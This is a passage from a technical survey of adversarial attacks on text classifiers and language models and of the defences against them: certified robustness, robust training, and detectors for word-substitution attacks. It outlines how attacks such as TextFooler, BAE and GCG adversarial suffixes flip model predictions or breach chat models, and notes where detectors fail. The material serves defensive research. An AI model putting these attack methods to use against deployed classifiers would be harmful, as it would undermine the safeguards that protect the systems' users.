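$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad \beta_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \beta_{ij} = 1$$

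If the weights are 0.7 on "film", 0.2 on "movie" and 0.1 on "picture", the model trains on a point close to "film". The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the synonyms. The training objective is the min-max one above, except that the search is over the weights $\beta$ instead of a ball around each word.

DNE draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. At test time it also averages its predictions over several randomly altered copies of the text. ASCC uses gradients to find the worst weights and pushes them towards a single synonym, so that the point stays near a word an attacker could use. Both methods depend on the developer's synonym list resembling the attacker's.

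### What a certificate covers

None of these methods guarantees that a better attack would fail. Certified methods prove, for a given text, that no change of a specified kind can alter the model's label.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) checks all listed synonym substitutions at once. Suppose one number in a word's vector is 0.4 for "film", 0.1 for "movie" and 0.6 for "picture". IBP passes the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.6 through the network. Multiplying by −2 and adding 1 gives the interval from −0.2 to 0.8, and setting negative numbers to zero then gives 0 to 0.8. The network's final output is a range of possible scores for each label. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, no combination of listed synonyms can change the prediction. With eight synonyms for each of 40 words, this guarantee covers about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$ texts. During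 training, the developer minimises the loss at the worst end of these ranges.

The ranges are wider than necessary because they include combinations of numbers that no synonym has, and the excess tends to grow from layer to layer. The proof therefore fails on many texts for which no attack could change the model's prediction.

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture. *CluCERT* (2025) gives the general form:

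$$g(w) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(T(w)) = c\big]$$

$T(w)$ is a randomly altered copy of the text $w$, and $g$ outputs the label that the base model $f$ gives most often across such copies. SAFER (2020) makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms, and RanMASK (2021) makes them by hiding random words.

The proof is easiest to follow with hidden words. Take a text of 40 words and hide 36 at random, so that the model labels each copy from the four that remain. If an attacker has replaced two words, this can only affect copies in which at least one of the two is visible. Their share is

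$$1 - \binom{38}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{4} \approx 19.2\%.$$

If the model assigns the correct label to more than 69.2% of the copies of the original text, that label keeps its majority after an attacker replaces any two words. This certificate holds for any replacement words, while the IBP and SAFER certificates cover only the synonyms on the developer's list. None of the three covers inserted or deleted words. *AdaptDel* (2025) also covers insertions and deletions, using copies with randomly deleted words.

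In practice the developer must estimate the shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a high probability that the developer chooses. Certification is also slow. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) compares its faster method against a standard of 2,000 model runs per input.

Certified accuracy should be a figure that no permitted attack can push lower, but published figures do not always meet this definition. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) train a model with a penalty on the growth bound matrix (GBM), a table of limits on how fast each output can change with each input number. They report 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, but that is the model's accuracy under one attack, PSO. The same model scores 76.8% under another attack, PWWS.

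### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues compared the main methods on BERT under the same attack conditions. An attacker could choose from at most 50 synonyms per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news item (44 words on average) or 10% in a movie review (208 words on average). The altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, and the attacker could query the model at most 50 times per word. Attackers and developers drew their synonyms from different embeddings. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random texts from each.

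They did not report training times, so the last column below follows from how each method works.

| Method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% | None |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% | Hundreds of queries per attacked text |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% | One pass per search step |
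| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% | One pass per search step |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% | Training cost times 30 (AG News) or 10 (IMDB) |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 90.4% | 28.0% | Search in training, 100 or 16 runs per prediction |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% | Search in training |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 100 or 16 runs per prediction |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 100 or 16 runs per prediction |

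FreeLB++ outperforms the competing methods by a wide margin, but Li and colleagues developed it themselves and chose its number of steps through experiments, while they ran the other methods with the settings from the original papers. PGD improved almost as much when they removed its limit too, so part of the lead comes from a longer search that other methods could also use. The ranking also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK scored 49.5%, compared with 43.9% for plain FreeLB and 41.8% for FreeLB++.

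When Li and colleagues gave the developers the attacker's synonym list instead of a separate one, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. Earlier papers had often tested with a shared list, although real attackers don't share theirs.

The way a method combines the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of a text can also inflate its results. SAFER reaches 31.8% when it averages the model's scores over the copies and 78.6% when it takes a vote over the predicted labels. Voting nearly always gives an output close to 0 or 1, so TextFooler doesn't get the graded scores it needs. Texts that fool the model may well still exist, and an attack that needs only the label might find them.

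### Does robust training lower clean accuracy?

In this benchmark, the effect of robust training on accuracy on clean text depended on the method. Training on altered embeddings raised BERT's clean accuracy slightly, by up to 1.1 points on IMDB. Data augmentation lowered it by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and ASCC lowered it by 2.2 points on news and 4.3 on reviews. Howe and colleagues, who trained on real attacked texts, found that clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

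The losses are much larger for certified training of small networks. Bouri and Saoud tested several methods on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. Yahoo! Answers is a set of questions on ten topics. ATFL trains on word swaps that a fast gradient-guided attack finds.

| Training of the BiLSTM | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PWWS | Yahoo, clean | Yahoo, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 12.2% |
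| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| ATFL | 85.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 61.7% |
| GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 67.0% |

IBP loses 11.5 points on IMDB and 20.4 on Yahoo. Each training pass through the IMDB data also takes almost five minutes, compared with 25 seconds for GBM. The scores under attack are not comparable with those for BERT, partly because this setup allows only eight synonyms per word.

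This pattern may arise because clean accuracy falls when the model has to give the same label across a region that contains real differences in meaning. Chiang and Lee found that neighbours in an embedding are often not synonyms, so a model that must treat them all alike has to ignore useful information. IBP makes this worse by adding points that belong to no word. Small changes to the embeddings of a pretrained model seem to act more like a general precaution against overfitting. Yoo and colleagues' warning that adversarial training usually hurts performance on normal text is therefore too broad, since it fits synonym regions and IBP well but not the embedding methods on BERT.

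In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a second penalty, on how fast the gradient can change. On Yahoo with a small convolutional network, they report 90.7% accuracy under PSO, against 67.3% for GBM. This apparently large gain comes with a large drop in clean accuracy, from 72.6% with ordinary training to 63.3%.

A model can't normally do better under attack than on clean text. This one seems to because Bouri and colleagues count only texts the model got right before the attack. As a share of all texts, the new method scores about $0.633 \times 0.907 = 57\%$. The GBM figures come from the earlier paper, which appears to count all texts. Measured over all texts, the new method trails GBM on both datasets and under all three attacks.

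The same caution applies to Bouri and Saoud's main result for BERT, 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. Most of the competing scores they list match those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which set its own limits on the attack, whereas Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings.

### Larger models and more computation

BERT is tiny by current standards, so it matters whether these results change with model size. Howe and colleagues turned ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends ten nonsense tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text instead of swapping synonyms, and uses gradients to choose tokens that change the classifier's prediction. A reader would notice the added tokens, but they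 don't change the correct label.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked at every size. Five rounds, or 5,000 training examples, cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reanalyses the spam data, reports that the number of examples needed to push GCG's success rate below 10% falls with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 38% as many examples. Each example takes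 about ten times as much computation to process, so the total computation still rises almost fourfold, though it falls relative to the computation used for pretraining.

Attackers can also use more computation, and Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly as they do, even against robustly trained models. At every model size they tested, when the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker needed more computation, but less than twice as much, to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less computation than attack, but they are extrapolating from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) supports this only in part. Among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones took up to 20 times as much computation to breach with GCG,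 but the attacks eventually succeeded about as often as on smaller ones.

The older benchmark scores therefore depend on the attack budget. FreeLB++ scored 51.5% accuracy against a greedy search with at most 50 queries per word, and a more thorough search could lower that score.

Training on altered embeddings seems less effective for chat models than it did for BERT. *MixAT* (2025) describes training on real adversarial prompts as requiring too much computation for large models, but finds that models trained on altered embeddings remain vulnerable to stronger text attacks. It proposes altering the embeddings of prompts that are already adversarial. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest examples and reports that attacks succeed less often, with a similar amount of computation.

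### Unfamiliar attacks and silent errors

Howe and colleagues also tested their trained classifiers on attacks not used in training. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the nonsense tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness but small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness, although Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it took so much compute. Training on a weak attack helped little against a strong one. In the 2026 reanalysis, GCG succeeded at least 10% of the time against every model trained on random suffixes, regardless of size.

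A developer can add a new attack to the training data once someone notices it, but a robustly trained model doesn't signal when it is under attack. A model trained with FreeLB++ mislabels 6.8% of clean movie reviews and 54.7% under attack by TextFooler, and users can't tell the wrong labels from the right ones by looking at them.

Randomised smoothing can give partial warning that an attack may have changed a text's label. If the received text's label is certified for up to three edits and the attacker made no more than three, the original would have received the same label, because edit distance is the same in both directions. An operator could send texts without such a certificate to a person. However, an attacker who makes more edits may reach a text for which the wrong label is certified.

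## Building a detector

A certificate from randomised smoothing can serve as a warning, but it takes many model runs per text. A detector can use much less computation because it only needs a score that is usually higher for attacked texts than for clean ones, not a proof.

### Why attacked texts stand out

Attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so attacked texts tend to sit just past the decision boundary, while clean texts are usually farther from it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which keeps lowering the loss on clean texts and so moves them away from the boundary, but does not include attacked texts.

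The model is less confident when it labels the attacked text than when it labels the original. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news item about an e-mail scam aimed at a police force. BERT classified it as science and technology with 97% confidence. After an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", BERT classified it as world news with only 54% confidence. In two other examples, confidence fell from 99% to 72% and from 99% to 63%.

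The simplest detector therefore flags any text whose most likely label has a low probability, which needs no extra model runs. In the tests in *ADDMU*, it did slightly better against TextFooler on all four datasets than RDE, a far more elaborate detector described below. In the same tests, RDE mostly caught attacked texts for which the model's top two labels had similar probabilities, and missed those for which they were far apart. RDE was largely finding texts near the boundary, whether or not anyone had attacked them. A review by someone unsure whether they liked a film is also near the boundary, so a detector that looks only at confidence will flag it too.

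Predictions on attacked texts are also easier to change. A clean review usually contains many words that support its label, so losing one makes little difference, whereas an attacked review often depends on a few swapped words for its wrong label. When Zheng and colleagues shifted the word vectors of clean and attacked news items in the direction that raised the loss, BERT's predictions flipped much more easily on the attacked items.

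Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, start from a different idea, the off-manifold conjecture. It holds that attacks push texts out of the "manifold", which is roughly the region of all possible texts where ordinary writing lies. Both explanations can apply to the same text, as with "hoax battalion leiter", which is strange English and also leaves the model unsure. But they suggest different detectors. A detector can test for fragility by changing the text and watching the prediction, or measure strangeness by comparing the text with clean ones.

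Neither sign is reliable when the swap changes what the text means. In *ADDMU*, crowdworkers relabelled short movie reviews that BAE had attacked. They judged that the sentiment had changed in about 60% of the reviews the paper's detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one review, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen". The model was right to classify that review as negative, and there is little reason for a detector to flag it.

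### Swapping rare words for common ones

FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions, 2021) relies on attackers' tendency to replace words with rarer ones. A writer usually picks a common word, so most of its synonyms are less common. The model was also trained on fewer examples of rare words, which may make its response to them less reliable.

The detector works in three steps:

1. Find every word that appears in the model's training data less often than some threshold.
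2. Replace each of these words with a more frequent synonym, if there is one.
3. Run the model on the old and new texts, and flag the input if the probability of the originally predicted label falls by more than a second threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker changes the review "The film is dull and far too long" to "The flick is wearisome and far too long", and the model now classifies it as positive with a probability of 0.56. In the training data, "flick" appears 80 times and "wearisome" 9 times, both below a threshold of 100, so FGWS replaces them with "movie" and "boring". The probability of "positive" drops by 0.52 to 0.04. If the second threshold is 0.10, the detector flags the review. Detection didn't require recovering the review's original words, since any common synonyms would probably have worked.

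An unaltered review that reads "A riveting flick" also contains a rare word, "flick". The model classifies the review as positive with a probability of 0.98, which falls to 0.97 when "movie" replaces "flick". A drop of 0.01 is too small to trigger the detector, so the review passes despite its rare word.

FGWS is weakest when the attacker's words are common. BAE picks words that fit the context, and many of them are frequent enough to escape replacement. If a text has no rare words, FGWS replaces nothing and the fall in confidence is zero, whether the text is clean or attacked, so no threshold can separate the two. Misspelled words often have no synonyms to look up, so Zhang and colleagues left FGWS out of their tests on character-level attacks. They also suggest that FGWS does well against PWWS because both take their synonyms from WordNet, so the detector can often undo the attacker's swap.

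Papers disagree about whether FGWS needs attacked texts. Zhu and colleagues list it among the methods that don't. But Yoo and colleagues followed the original procedure and tuned the frequency threshold on attacked validation texts, separately for each attack. An operator could guess the threshold or set it from clean text alone, but the published results would then be a poor guide to how well FGWS works.

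### Removing one word at a time

FGWS tests only the rare words. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, test all of them. Their score, word-level differential reaction (WDR), uses the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. For each word $x_i$, the detector replaces the word with an "unknown word" token and computes

$$\text{WDR}(x_i, f) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

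Here $y^*$ is the label that the model gave the full text, and $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ is the logit for label $y$ without the word $x_i$. The score is the predicted label's lead after the word is removed, not a change as its name suggests. A negative score means that removing the word flips the label.

Mosca and colleagues illustrate this with a review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls the film "a sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the model classify the review as positive.

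| Word removed | Lead of "negative", original review | Lead of "positive", attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "worst" from the original review halves the lead but doesn't flip the label. In the attacked review, removing either swapped word restores the correct label. Removing "absolutely", which the attacker didn't change, also eliminates most of the lead. An attacked text can therefore be sensitive to the removal of many words, including ones the attacker left alone.

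A second classifier uses the list of scores to classify a text as clean or attacked. Mosca and colleagues sorted the scores, so the position of a word in the text doesn't matter, and padded the list with zeros to a fixed length. They trained this classifier on 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked texts. It has 29 small decision trees, but five other types of model did almost as well, which suggests that the useful information is already in the scores. The first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence on its output, probably because two or three word swaps are enough to change the target model's prediction for most texts.

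Since the list doesn't depend on the number of labels, Mosca and colleagues could train the detector on movie reviews and use it on news, or train it on the PWWS attack and use it against others. The detector did worse on short movie reviews. In a ten-word review, a single unaltered word can decide the label, so removing it resembles undoing an attack.

WDR works with models that return only probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so an operator can compute the score from the probabilities as long as the service doesn't round them too much.

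The method's main drawback is that it runs the model once per word. Zhu and colleagues timed it on 2,444 news items with a median length of 44 words. The victim model alone took 8.9 seconds to label them, and WDR took 384.1 seconds, about 43 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, MLMD (masked language model-based detection), masks each word in turn, fills the gap with each of a masked language model's top three predictions, and runs the victim model on each resulting text. The score is the share of these texts that keep the original label. The masked language model tends to predict ordinary words, so refilling a clean text usually leaves its label unchanged. In an attacked text, it tends to replace the odd word with a more normal one, and the label often flips back to what it was before the attack.

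MLMD needs only labels, so it works even when the victim model's confidence scores are hidden. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses the scores and found only a slight improvement. MLMD takes more computation than WDR, with three victim-model runs and one language-model run per word. Averaging over the whole text can weaken the signal. In a 200-word review where masking only two words flips the label, at most 6 of the 600 refilled texts change label, so the score is at least 0.99. The detector can catch such a review only if clean ones score even closer to 1, whereas WDR's sorted list would put the two decisive words at one end. VoteTRANS (2023) also needs only labels. It swaps in synonyms and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, so its computation grows with the number of words times the number of swaps tried per word.

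### Randomising the model and the text

*ADDMU* combines two measures of how much a prediction depends on chance. One comes from the model and the other from the text.

The model's part uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training is finished. The detector turns it back on, runs the same text $N_m$ times, and measures how much the probabilities vary:

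$$MU(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_m} \sum_{j=1}^{N_m} (p_{ij} - \bar{p}_i)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of label $i$ in run $j$, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average over all runs, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. If there are two labels and three runs give "positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the variance is about 0.027. If the runs instead give 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the variance is less than 0.0001.

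For the text's part, the detector leaves the model alone and masks random words:

$$DU(x) = \frac{1}{N_d} \sum_{i=1}^{N_d} \big(1 - p_y(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_{N_d}$ are the masked copies and $p_y$ is the probability of $y$, the label that the full text received. The score is an average loss of confidence, not a variance. If four copies give that label probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the score is 0.39.

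The two scores have different scales, so they can't simply be added. The detector converts each to a p-value, which is the share of clean texts that score at least as high. If a text's dropout score is higher than that of 92% of clean texts, its p-value $q_m$ is 0.08. Fisher's method then combines $q_m$ with the masking p-value $q_d$. For clean texts with independent scores,

$$-2\,(\ln q_m + \ln q_d)$$

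follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined p-value works out as $q(1 - \ln q)$, where $q = q_m q_d$. With $q_m = 0.08$ and $q_d = 0.03$, the product is 0.0024 and the combined p-value is about 0.017. An operator who flags texts below 0.02 would pass this one on either score alone but flag it on both together.

The two scores are probably not independent, because an uncertain prediction should be sensitive to both dropout and masking. The combined p-value is therefore not an exact false alarm rate. This doesn't affect the ranking of texts, because the ranking depends only on the product of the two p-values, but an operator should set the threshold by counting false alarms on clean texts from outside the training data. *ADDMU* takes its clean scores from part of the training data, where the model's confidence may be higher than on new texts.

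For most tasks, the detector uses 10 dropout runs and 100 masked copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words masked. Textual entailment needed lighter masking, with 25 copies at 10%. The masking score was less useful there, perhaps because hiding a few words can change whether one sentence follows from another. Combining the dropout and masking scores gave the best result in 70 of 96 comparisons, but each has some use alone. An operator who can't switch on dropout in someone else's model could still use the masking score.

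*ADDMU* describes its setting as unsupervised, meaning the detector never trains on attacked texts. But it tuned the number of runs and the masking rates on attacked validation texts, as FGWS did with its frequency threshold. The theory behind the method is that a model can assign a high probability and still be sensitive to random changes.

### How steeply the loss rises

Random masking may miss the changes that matter most. Zheng and colleagues look for the worst one. Their detector searches a small region around the text's word vectors for the point where the loss is highest:

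$$\max_{\|x - x_0\|_F \le \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*)$$

$x_0$ holds the vectors of the received text, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the region. The subscript $F$ means distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The detector has no access to the true label, so it uses the predicted label $y^*$. It flags texts whose loss can rise sharply within the region.

Suppose the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. For a clean review, the search might lower $p$ from 0.98 to 0.90, which raises the loss by 0.09. For an attacked review near the boundary, it might lower $p$ from 0.60 to 0.05, which raises the loss by 2.48. Zheng and colleagues call this property sharpness because the loss forms a steep, narrow valley when plotted around attacked texts and a wide, flat one around clean texts.

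The search uses the projected gradient descent of robust training, except that it runs when a text comes in and doesn't change the model's parameters. Each step also moves every number in the word vectors up or down by the step size $\eta$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

With a fixed step size, the search gets close to the highest loss for some texts and stops well short for others. Their scores are then hard to compare, because a low score may only mean that the search was unfinished. Zheng and colleagues track progress with the Frank-Wolfe gap:

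$$g(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x_0\|_F \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^k, \nabla \ell(x^k) \rangle = \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x^k)\|_F - \langle x^k - x_0, \nabla \ell(x^k) \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The gap estimates how much further the loss could rise inside the region if the current slope continued. It is zero when the slope is zero or the point is as far as it can go in the steepest direction. The published formula has $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in place of $\epsilon$, which would be correct if $\epsilon$ limited the squared distance.

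The step size then shrinks with the gap:

$$\eta_k = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g_{min} - g(x^k)}{g_{min} - g(x^0)} \cdot \eta_0 \right\}$$

$\eta_0$ is the first step size and $g_{min}$ is the gap at which the search should stop. For example, if $\eta_0$ is 0.03, $g_{min}$ is 0.3 and the gap starts at 1.5, then when the gap has fallen to 0.9, the fraction is $-0.6 / -1.2 = 0.5$ and the step is 0.015. Once the gap is below 0.3, the fraction is negative and the step is zero.

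The paper prints "min" where the formula above has "max", which must be a mistake. The fraction is positive at the start, so "min" would make the step size zero and the search would never move. With "max", the step size falls in a straight line to zero, as the paper describes. Removing the adaptive step lowered the detector's AUC on short movie reviews from 95.4% to 81.1%.

Sharpness is closely related to confidence. When the model is nearly certain of its prediction, the loss is almost flat, so the gap starts small and the search may stop immediately with a low score. A low score is appropriate for clean text, but an attacked text would also receive one if the model were equally certain about it.

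The method takes up to 10 steps per text, each with a forward and a backward pass, and needs access to the model's gradients and word vectors. Zheng and colleagues chose the number of steps, the step size and the threshold using attacked validation texts. The product of the step size and the number of steps mattered more than either alone, so a builder can save computation by using fewer, larger steps.

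### Masking the words that look replaced

Zhu and colleagues' detector, RTD-Guard, needs only one changed copy of the text because it uses a separate model to choose which words to mask. That model is the discriminator from ELECTRA, a 2020 language model made up of two networks. During training, the other network, the generator, replaces about 15% of the tokens in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator classifies each token as original or replaced. This task, called replaced-token detection, gives RTD-Guard its name and is very similar to finding an attacker's swaps. Anyone can download the trained discriminator.

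RTD-Guard runs the discriminator on the incoming text, masks the five tokens most likely to be replacements, and compares the victim model's confidence before and after:

$$S_x = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

$c$ is the label predicted for the full text $x$, and $x^m$ is the masked text. By default, the detector flags scores above 0.09, which correspond to a shift in confidence of more than 0.3.

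In the police example, the masked tokens included "hoax", "battalion" and the first half of "leiter". With these masked, BERT again classified the text as science and technology, with 96% confidence. The probability of world news fell from 54% to at most 4%, so the score is at least $0.50^2 = 0.25$ and the detector flags the text. The discriminator also marked the untouched word "chief" in "police chief", but this did no harm.

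Masking an unaltered word usually has little effect on the prediction in clean texts as well, because the tokens that look most out of place there tend to be names and rare terms, which seldom decide the label. This gives RTD-Guard an advantage over GradMask (2022), a similar detector that uses gradients to find the words that most influence the prediction. Those are often the swapped words in an attacked text, but in a clean review they are words like "wonderful" and "awful", so masking several can change the label and cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask got worse as it masked more words, while RTD-Guard stayed stable or improved.

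RTD-Guard worked about as well when it deleted the suspicious words, or replaced them with a language model's suggestions, as when it masked them, so it can also be used with a victim model that has no mask token. Because the score squares the change in confidence, a rise counts as much as a fall. For example, a hesitant but unaltered review might go from 54% to 95% positive when its odd words are removed. Its score is 0.17 and the detector flags it, even though the model has become more confident in the same label. A builder could avoid this by counting only falls.

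RTD-Guard needs one run of the discriminator and two runs of the victim model, one of which produces the label anyway. On the 2,444 news items, it took 35.3 seconds. That is about four times the 8.9 seconds for labelling alone, though Zhu and colleagues call it only marginally more. The added delay is still small, at about 11 milliseconds per text on a single graphics card. A smaller discriminator, with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, cut the total to 28.8 seconds but caught somewhat fewer attacks.

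The detector needs a discriminator for the language of the text. The English one can't be relied on for other languages or for posts that mix languages.

### How surprising the text is

Perplexity filtering doesn't involve the victim model at all. It asks how well a language model such as GPT-2 can predict each word from the words before it:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

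A perplexity of 55 means the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely words. The filter flags texts with high perplexity.

A few odd words barely change the average in a long text. Suppose that each word of a 40-word review adds 4 to the sum of negative logarithms, which gives a perplexity of 55. If an attacker swaps two words and the sum goes up by 14, the average rises to 4.35 and the perplexity to 77. In a 160-word review, the same two swaps raise the perplexity only to 60, which is well within the range of ordinary writing. A builder could look at the most surprising words instead of the average, and RTD-Guard does something close to this with its discriminator.

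Perplexity is also poorly suited to detecting attacks such as BAE, which use a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, perplexity was better than guessing but too weak to serve as a detector alone. It is likely to flag honest writers who use slang, dialect or a second language, because it doesn't measure whether their unusual words affect the label.

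A perplexity filter works the same way whatever model it protects, needs no attacked texts, and doesn't change when the developer retrains the classifier. Pushing a text further past the classifier's decision boundary doesn't lower its perplexity. Fisher's method can combine any scores that can be turned into p-values, so an operator could use it to combine perplexity with a detector that depends on the boundary.

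### How far the text is from the training data

Yoo and colleagues compare texts by their features inside the victim model. These features are the 768 numbers that BERT computes to represent each text before it assigns a label. Texts with the same label form a cluster. An attacked text often falls between clusters or at the edge of one, where clean texts are rare.

To measure this, the detector fits a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the features of the training texts with each label. The fit consists of the cluster's average $\mu_k$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The density of a new text with features $z$ is proportional to

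$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \mu_k)^T\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (z - \mu_k)\right)$$

The detector flags texts with low density. The product inside the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the cluster. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a text differs from the average by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. The squared distance is $4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5$. The smaller deviation contributes 4 of the 5 because clean texts hardly vary in that direction.

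This plain version is called MLE, after maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit the averages and covariances. It comes from a 2018 detector for images, which also trained a classifier on top with attacked examples. Yoo and colleagues left out the classifier so that the detector needs only clean texts.

The plain version has trouble with 768 dimensions because the features of the training texts barely vary in some directions, with variances around $10^{-12}$. The squared distance is divided by these variances, so a deviation of 0.001 adds a million to it, and rounding errors can outweigh everything else. A few outliers among the training texts can also pull the average towards themselves and stretch the covariance, so that attacked texts no longer look far away.

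Robust density estimation (RDE) deals with both. It first reduces the 768 numbers to 100 with kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. The kernel version does the same after describing each text by its similarity to others, which decreases with distance, so it can also capture curved patterns. This removes the near-constant directions, so the covariance matrix can be inverted safely.

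RDE then estimates the average and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant, a method from 1984. It looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the cluster's volume, and ignores the rest of the data. In one dimension, this is the subset with the lowest variance. For the numbers 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 40, the ordinary average is 15.3. The tightest four are 9, 10, 10 and 11, with an average of 10, so the outlier has no effect. By default, RDE keeps slightly more than half of the texts. With 4,000 texts and 100 dimensions, it keeps about 2,050.

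Fitting all this takes about 25 seconds, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model changes. Once fitted, RDE needs no extra runs of the victim model, because the features come from the same run that produces the label. Its calculations still take time, which Zhu and colleagues measured at 63.9 seconds for the 2,444 news items, compared with 40.6 for the plain Gaussian. A better implementation could probably reduce both.

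Yoo and colleagues kept the same settings for every attack and dataset, so RDE's results don't depend on tuning with attacked texts. RDE compares a text with clean ones, but it still depends on the decision boundary, because its features are the ones the model uses to choose the label, and a text that lies between two clusters will usually get an uncertain prediction. *ADDMU* suggests that density methods of this kind merely approximate the model's own probabilities, which would explain why flagging low-confidence predictions worked about as well.

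### Which detector to build

An operator who runs their own classifier should start with the confidence check, because it needs only the label's probability, and then see whether RDE or sharpness adds enough to justify the extra work. If another company hosts the model and returns probabilities, RTD-Guard and FGWS are the least demanding options that still test how the model reacts. If it returns only labels, the remaining options are MLMD, VoteTRANS and perplexity.

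The volume of text matters as much as access. A platform that labels a million 160-word reviews a day would need 161 million model runs a day with WDR and 2 million with RTD-Guard. WDR is easier to justify for a small number of important documents, or as a second check on texts flagged by a detector that needs fewer model runs.

Attacked texts are easy to make with public attacks, so the main concern with relying on them is whether the detector also works against other attacks. A detector tuned on TextFooler may have the wrong settings for a different attack. WDR transferred well between several attacks, but all of them were word-substitution attacks that stop once the label flips.

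The last column of the table counts runs beyond the one that labels the text.

| Detector | What the score measures | Access to the victim model | Use of attacked texts | Extra runs for a 160-word review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Probability of the predicted label | Probabilities | None | None |
| FGWS | Fall in confidence after swapping rare words | Probabilities | Tuning the frequency threshold | 1 |
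| WDR | Lead of the predicted label without each word | Logits or probabilities | Training the detector | 160 |
| MLMD | Share of refilled texts that keep the label | Labels | Setting the threshold | 480, plus 160 of a masked language model |
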